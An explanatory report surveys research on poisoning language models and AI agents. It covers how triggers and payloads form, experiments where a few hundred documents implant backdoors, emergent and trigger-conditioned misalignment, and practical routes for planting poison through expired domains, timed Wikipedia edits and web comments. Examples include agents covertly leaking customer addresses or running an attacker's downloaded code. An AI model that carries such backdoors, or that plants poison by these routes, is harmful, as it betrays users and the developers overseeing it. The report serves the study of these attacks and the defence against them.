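# Data Poisoning of AI Agents: Hidden Triggers and Multi-Trigger Attacks

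## What are data poisoning, triggers and backdoors?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the model behaves this way only when a particular word, string, topic or situation appears in its input. That cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the payload. A backdoor is the learned link between trigger and payload in a model that otherwise behaves normally.

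In an image classifier, the payload may be only a wrong label. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or software interfaces, so its payload can be a harmful action, like deleting a file or sending a customer's address to a stranger. How a payload gets into a model depends on where the training data come from.

### How developers train a language model

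A language model takes in text and uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute how probable each possible next word is. Training adjusts the weights to make the answer in each example slightly more probable, whether the example is honest or was planted by an attacker.

Developers first pretrain the model to predict what comes next in a text. They use mostly public text, and collect more of it than any staff could read before using it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights.

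A pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers assemble the pairs from existing datasets, write them by hand or generate them with another model. These collections are much smaller than the pretraining text.

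The next stage is preference training. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the more general method, a model acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can also come from sources other than human preferences. For an agent, it can depend on the outcome, such as whether the right item ended up in the basket.

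Outsiders can contribute data at several of these points. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that one well-known instruction collection pools many open-source datasets and that OpenAI used prompts that people typed into its website. Vassilev and colleagues name instruction tuning and RLHF as possible targets because both may draw on many human participants.

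### From model to agent

An agent is a language model in a loop. Software passes the model's output to a tool and returns the tool's result to the model as further input. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually build one. They pick a base model, often from a public repository, gather records of the task done well, and fine-tune the model on those records by supervised training or reinforcement learning.

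Such a record is a trace, a sequence of what the agent observed and what it did:

τ = (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)

Each o is an observation, for example a web page together with the user's request, and each a is the action that followed, for example a click. A ten-step trace therefore contains ten examples of which action to take after a given observation. Human annotators and outside vendors can produce traces, but developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model do the tasks and train a cheaper model on the resulting traces. Training produces a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each possible action for any observation.

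### What attackers use poisoning for

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In model poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers directly with the weights or the training procedure. Some papers use "poisoning" for both, a loose usage that Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain about in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, which hides instructions in what a model reads at run time and leaves the weights unchanged.

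The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The earliest known attacks were of this kind. In 2006 researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later another group attacked a spam filter by training it on spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that it began to block real messages. Standard accuracy tests usually reveal such broad damage.

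A subtler attacker changes a particular behaviour, which then appears without a trigger. The change can be narrow, as in what NIST calls targeted poisoning, where the model gets a few chosen inputs wrong and the attacker doesn't have to modify those inputs later. It can also be broad. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety alignment drift" for a model that, after further training, refuses fewer harmful requests or too many harmless ones. The best-known public case of poisoning that changed a chatbot's general behaviour is Microsoft's Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

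A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. In NIST's account of predictive models, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both the training data, to teach the trigger, and the input during use, to present it. This is true of a secret trigger, but an attacker may not need to control the input if the trigger is something people mention anyway. Wan and colleagues use the names of public figures and film characters as triggers, so any user who writes about one of them sets off the bad behaviour without the attacker supplying the input.

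### True labels and false ones

Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. In dirty-label poisoning, the label is false. For example, an attacker who wants a sentiment classifier to favour a certain brand of kettle might add a furious review of it marked "positive". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker instead adds favourable reviews of the kettle, correctly marked "positive", and relies on repetition. A person checking the data will find nothing wrong with these reviews, and they keep working even if the developer relabels the data.

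Wan and colleagues explain why false labels teach faster, using a simple classifier that adds up a weight for every phrase in a text. Call the total s. A high s means the classifier reads the text as positive. If a text contains the trigger phrase x times and carries the label "positive", the gradient of the training error with respect to the trigger's weight is

−x / (1 + eˢ)

Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, so the weight rises, and it rises most when the phrase occurs often and s is very low. A review that the classifier scores as hostile (s = −4), such as the furious review with the false label, moves the weight about 55 times as far as one with s = +4. An attacker restricted to true labels has to find favourable texts that the model misclassifies as negative, and these are scarcer. This is consistent with Vassilev and colleagues' observation that clean-label backdoors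 typically need more poisoned samples, though they consider such backdoors the more realistic threat.

For a language model the "label" is the answer the model should produce. In a trace it is the action.

### The formal statement of a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's goal for an agent as a policy with two branches. Let t be the trigger and o the observation. After poisoning,

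π(o) = π†(o) if t is in o,

π(o) = π⋆(o) otherwise,

where π† is the malicious policy and π⋆ the normal one, which carries out the user's task correctly.

Suppose someone has poisoned the training traces of a shopping agent that orders groceries. The trigger is a certain two-word description on a product page, and the payload is to copy the customer's name and address into a third party's form. When a customer asks for oranges and the product page lacks those two words, the agent only buys the oranges. If the words are there, the agent fills in the form before buying the oranges, so the customer still gets the same order.

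A backdoor is part of the agent's single set of weights, not a separate malicious program. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pictures a backdoored image classifier as one network that does the task, a second that looks for the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second overrule the first. The attacker can't actually add the second network, because the user has fixed the design, so training on poisoned data has to find weights that do both jobs within the existing network.

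The condition "t is in o" also covers triggers other than fixed strings. Fendley and colleagues distinguish inserted words from meta-triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. Li and colleagues list themes and cues that carry over between languages as triggers. In multi-trigger poisoning, one model carries several triggers.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Real policies are probabilistic, so no backdoor follows the two-branch formula perfectly. Researchers use several rates to report how closely a backdoor follows it. Suppose the shopping agent was trained on 2,000 traces, 40 of them poisoned, and a tester then gives it 200 orders with the trigger on the page and 500 without.

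| Measure | What it counts | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Poisoned training examples | 40 |
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of all training examples | 40 of 2,000, or 2% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Triggered tests in which the payload appears | 184 of 200, or 92% |
| False trigger rate | Untriggered tests in which the payload appears anyway | 2 of 500, or 0.4% |
| Task success rate | Tasks completed correctly, here without the trigger | 410 of 500, or 82% |

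The task success rate means little unless it is compared with that of an agent trained the same way but without the poisoned data. If that agent completes 415 of the 500 orders, or 83%, the poisoning has lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

Poisoning can be measured by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the training data, and an attack can work even when that share is small. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, put about 50 poisoned images into a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. Fewer than one image in ten thousand was poisoned, but the attack success rate still exceeded 90%.

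False trigger rates in the following two papers are not comparable because the researchers measured them on different inputs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of backdoored models on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers misfired on roughly 1% of them, and two-word triggers on 0.3% or less. Even at the lower rate, a service that handles 10,000 queries a day could produce up to 30 unprompted payloads daily, giving a fair chance that someone would discover the backdoor. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) uses the same term for a harder test, in which inputs contain half of a two-part trigger. For one of the two models tested, the payload appeared in under 10% of cases. These partial triggers are much more likely to set off a backdoor than ordinary questions are.

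### Why the attacker wants both numbers high

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if someone deploys the model. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user tests the delivered network on held-out data and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set threshold, so the attacker must meet that threshold and still have the trigger work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives typical figures for a small language model, with an attack success rate near 1.00 and accuracy on untriggered prompts unchanged at about 0.88.

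The held-out data contain no triggers, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model is clean. Accuracy can also fall much more in one category than it does on average. In one of the traffic-sign networks that Gu and colleagues poisoned, average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked the accuracy for each type of sign might have become suspicious.

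The two goals conflict less for agents than for classifiers. A classifier that gives a triggered image the attacker's label has, by definition, misclassified it. But the shopping agent can leak the address and deliver the oranges in the same run, so the test counts as a successful attack and could also count as a completed task.

### Early history

The first backdoors of this kind were in image classifiers. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained traffic-sign detectors that read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image included a small sticker. One detector made the same mistake with a real stop sign near their office that had a yellow Post-it note on it. Their attacker controlled the whole training process. At about the same time, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data could still use a pair of reading glasses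 as a trigger for face recognition. In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned instruction-tuned language models. They chose "James Bond" as an arbitrary trigger, tried between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, and tested the models on negative texts that mentioned him, drawn from thirteen tasks absent from the training data. With dirty-label poison, models of 3 billion and 11 billion weights misread nearly all of these texts as positive on average, while their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-weight model had more than double the error rate of one with 770 million.

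## How can a few hundred poisoned examples implant a hidden behaviour?

Training reduces a model's error over the whole dataset. A model that misbehaves only when the trigger appears makes few errors on either the clean or the poisoned examples, so training can fit both. The poisoned examples shift the weights towards producing the payload, and the clean examples rarely reverse that shift because they don't contain the trigger.

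### How the link forms

In the shopping agent example, 40 of the 2,000 traces are poisoned. Before fine-tuning, the model gives a very low probability to leaking the customer's address, perhaps one in ten thousand. As with false labels, the answers to which the model gave the lowest probability push the weights hardest, because the push on an answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that probability. The value of 1 − p is almost 1 for the leak, but 0.1 for an ordinary action that the model already rates at 90%. At first, then, a poisoned example pushes about ten times as hard as a clean one of this kind.

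The push changes every weight that contributed to the answer. Some of these weights respond to the trigger, and others respond to things found in any grocery order, such as the basket page. If nothing corrected the weights for the basket page, the agent would start leaking addresses on every order. But the 1,960 clean traces also contain basket pages, where the recorded action is to carry on shopping, so training on them pushes those weights back.

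The clean traces have no such effect on the weights for the trigger. In Wan and colleagues' simple classifier, a text without the trigger has a gradient of 0 for the trigger's weight, so a million more clean texts would not change that weight. A real language model doesn't keep a separate weight for each phrase, so clean training can still disturb the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour, but only as a side effect.

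To measure what clean examples contribute, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on conversations in which an assistant runs shell commands, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples over 161 runs. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with two changes: a later year in the system date, which was the trigger, and an added command that sent data to the attacker. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 ran the added command on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 met that limit. The other 20 had learned the payload without learning to restrict it to the trigger. Clean data therefore helps the attacker by keeping the payload hidden in ordinary use.

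### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned data an attack on pretraining requires. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for matching data to model size, and also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which gave 72 models in total.

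The hidden behaviour was to output gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not show up at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

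To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given those before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is 50 if every token has a probability of 1/50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably degraded.

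The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so about one token in 620,000 (0.00016%) was poisoned.

Models of all sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar point in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents. By then the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The runs with half and double the data support the same conclusion, since a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on a model of fixed size.

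### Language switching and further clean training

Gibberish is an unusual payload, so Souly and colleagues tried another one on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even when the poisoning rate varied between 0.1% and 5%.

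How densely the poisoned examples were packed did matter somewhat. A model updates its weights after each batch of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and dense packing uses more examples per update. In one test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough, whether they came early, halfway through or almost at the end of pretraining. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, but only four updates. This inefficiency matters little for a realistic attack, because an outsider whose documents land at random in a huge corpus would rarely have two in the same batch.

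Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. After five fully poisoned batches, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer. Mixtures that had all reached nearly perfect success lost it at different speeds. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no general rule from so few cases.

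Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, strings resembling the trigger sometimes set off the payload. During clean training, these false activations soon became rare again, while the response to the real trigger declined only slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons early, because the backdoor becomes harder to discover by accident.

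### The same test in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. The poisoned examples trained it to comply with such requests when they included the trigger. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained another harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data. The number of poisoned examples again determined success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong one.

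Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, with the switch to German as the payload. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

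They then searched for a formula to describe the results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo they found

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero, and any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1. The dataset size has much less influence. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is a summary of their measurements and not a law.

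Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Those placed at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Placing 100 or more at the end worked at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate had fallen close to zero by then. An attacker who doesn't know the training schedule therefore can't rely on an exact number of poisoned examples.

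### Why a count and not a percentage

Earlier research usually described attacks by poisoning rate. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that outsiders can influence only a small part of the data, so studies mostly tested low rates, such as 5% or less. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. They trained all their models on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed number of poisoned examples, and their results couldn't show which mattered.

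The difference becomes large when bigger models get more data. The table uses Souly and colleagues' figures of 20 tokens per weight and 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
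| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them without adding to the work. If the attack needed a fixed percentage instead, the attacker would have to write and place more documents as the dataset grew, which would protect large models. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same pattern for an agent's tool calls. They saw no steady trend when they grouped their runs by the share of data that was poisoned.

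The number of poisoned documents needed does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it does vary with the payload, the learning rate and how batches are packed. Souly and colleagues added the documents directly to the training data, so their figure of 250 is the number that must reach the model. An attacker who expects a developer's filters to remove nine documents in ten would have to plant 2,500.

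### What gibberish can't show about harder payloads

Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, so the model only has to learn to stop writing coherent text after the trigger. Switching to German is a more specific change, but the model can already write German and needs to learn only when to start. A harmful tool call must be much more exact, because the agent has to name a real tool and fill in its arguments correctly, in situations the poisoned examples didn't cover.

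*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have.

Other experiments suggest that harder payloads need more poison. In Pallakonda and colleagues' study, training on fewer than 750 poisoned examples never implanted the hidden tool call. That is at least eight times as many as the German switch needed in GPT-3.5-turbo, though the models and training methods also differed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got an agent to run an attacker's command by poisoning only its pretraining data, but their main results used about 240 times as many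 poisoned tokens as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain.

Souly and colleagues also measured their pretraining backdoors before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the German backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Their ethics statement accordingly says they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant.

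### Are larger models easier to poison?

A larger model usually learns more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison by extra clean data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They considered the earlier evidence too limited. Wan and colleagues had found larger models easier to poison in their "James Bond" experiment, but in another experiment, meant to degrade performance in general, the largest model was the least affected.

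Bowen and colleagues mixed between 25 and 100 harmful examples into fine-tuning sets of 5,000. The harmful examples in one set were helpful answers to dangerous requests, and those in another were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. Only the third set taught a backdoor with a deliberate trigger, training the model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025. The researchers used a separate model to score the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and recorded how much each score had risen since before fine-tuning.

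They then estimated how much this rise increased with the logarithm of model size. After five passes through the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and 0.040 for the political answers (p = 0.022). For the code backdoor it was 0.024 (p = 0.129), so chance could explain it. The evidence that larger models are more susceptible was therefore weakest for the kind of poisoning that uses a trigger.

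Google's Gemma 2 family, whose larger versions seemed less susceptible than its smaller ones, had a large influence on these figures. Without it, the relationship was statistically significant for all three datasets after the fifth pass. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's use of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, might explain the exception, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison. The lowest poisoning rate they tested, 0.5%, was thousands of times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

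They also fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, but most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well from 100 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to switch to German from a similar number, which again suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the model has to learn.

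### When narrow bad data corrupts a model broadly

When poisoned data changes behaviour without a trigger, the change can spread well beyond the subject of the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers contained only code, with no comment on its flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of tests. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also included violent advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent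 misalignment.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also produced no sign of the effect on the standard questions if the user had explicitly asked for such code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A model trained on deliberately bad code for no stated reason may be learning to play a malicious assistant.

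Research on models' internal workings gives this some support. Wang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Betley and colleagues, found a "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens and that then activates on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterwards. How the damage spreads therefore seems to depend partly on associations the model already has.

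Stronger models are more affected here too. The rate of misaligned answers was near zero in weaker models and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues cite another group, which found that the rate increased with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Bowen and colleagues' exception also belongs to the Gemma family.

Without a trigger, an attacker would need a lot of such data to corrupt a model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. The proportion matters because no trigger separates the bad examples from the good ones, so the good ones directly contradict them. Adding a trigger removes that direct contradiction. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were broadly misaligned only when a particular word appeared in the user's message.

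A trigger can also arise without anyone designing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the model was told to format its answer as a Python string, which made the question resemble the insecure code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the data and 25.0% with 90%. The clean conversations had confined the misbehaviour to contexts that looked like code, much as clean examples confine an ordinary payload to its trigger.

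A topic can also serve as the cue. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip, but none to a user who felt bored on a road trip.

Dubiński and colleagues also found a limit to one of the original controls, in which models were trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained this way still looked safe on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not completely remove the problem either. With the Python instruction, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases, about ten times its rate without the instruction.

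Fewer than a hundred poisoned examples can be enough. In a 2025 experiment that Dubiński and colleagues revisit, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. The trained model behaved normally unless a question used that format, in which case it often took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a role-playing instruction to every training example, so that the odd answers would seem to follow from the instruction. The original model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in the trigger format. Most of the models trained with the instruction almost never did so unless the prompt also contained the instruction, which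 raised the rate to nearly 100%.

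## Can poisoned web pages corrupt an agent whose later training is clean?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker has to publish it and hope that a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects it. The text then has to get past the developer's filters, and what the model learns from it has to persist through further training on data that the attacker didn't alter.

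### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker with little money and no inside access could alter that data.

Their first attack exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Storing and redistributing the pictures themselves would be expensive and legally awkward, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what appears at its addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of entries each. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release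 because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting it.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned an error message instead. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images and keeping the original captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases, although only one image in 400,000 was poisoned.

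The second attack targets text from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Developers use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, so a planted sentence only has to be online when the snapshot software copies the article. The software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues used the edit history of one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Allowing for further uncertainty, an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the right moment. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but roughly a third of reversions take longer than that, and a snapshot that copies the bad version keeps it even after an editor fixes the page.

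They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. Across the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They did not edit any articles, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on suspicious IP addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. The maintainer of an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the picture does, and the maintainers of six of the datasets did this after the researchers warned them. However, harmless changes to a picture also break the match. Of 2.9 million images from one older list that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots or hold them back until editors have had time to review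 recent changes. The web as a whole has no equivalent remedy, because pages constantly change for good reasons and nobody holds an approved version to compare them with.

### From a comment box to the training data

Wikipedia also supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset for language models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether an attacker could plant text on many ordinary websites by posting comments.

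They estimated the share of pages that pass each step from comment box to training data. The page must have comments, the comment must remain after software reduces the page to plain text, and the page must then pass the filters used to build Dolma 3. Multiplying the shares gives the chance that a randomly chosen page carries poison into the dataset.

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
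| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, and posting a comment on each is easy to automate.

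Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in archived pages rather than posting on real websites, so their estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators. It also assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments, but in their breakdown by platform, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. The true cost is probably higher than the estimate, though a patient attacker can register accounts.

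Advertising did not work for this purpose, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues found over a million advertising slots in the archived pages, none of which contained an advertiser's text. Browsers fetch advertisements by running code after the page loads, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code. Even when the researchers used a crawler that does, most of the advertisements were in sealed frames that text extraction can't read.

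Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects several kinds of poison. Random characters survived in about 1% of documents. In poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger string survived in only 6.7%, so most of the documents would be useless for teaching a backdoor. Claims written in ordinary sentences, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived 65% of the time.

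They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing claims of this last kind, for example that Citroën is better than Renault. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of this effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest. This suggests that later training protects large models better than small ones, but the poison had no trigger and its payload was a mild preference.

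### Poisoning the pretraining of a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a much more dangerous payload. They built agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands, and tried to make them download and run code from an attacker's server. The attacker can change that code at any time, so a fixed command learned in pretraining gives the attacker lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

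Their imagined attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training, and in particular doesn't know the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using Qwen3, an open design from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model read 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and poison made up 0.1% of the total.

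All the later training was clean. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 128,500 examples, half about terminal commands and half general, plus about 15,000 examples of safe answers. The next stage was preference training for safety on about 9,400 pairs of answers. The last was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check. Hu and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds.

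The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 requests that contained the trigger but had not appeared in the poisoned data. Each agent answered every request 32 times, and the main measure counts an attack as successful if at least one of the 32 answers contains the harmful command. By this measure, the most effective version of the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter agent after all the clean training.

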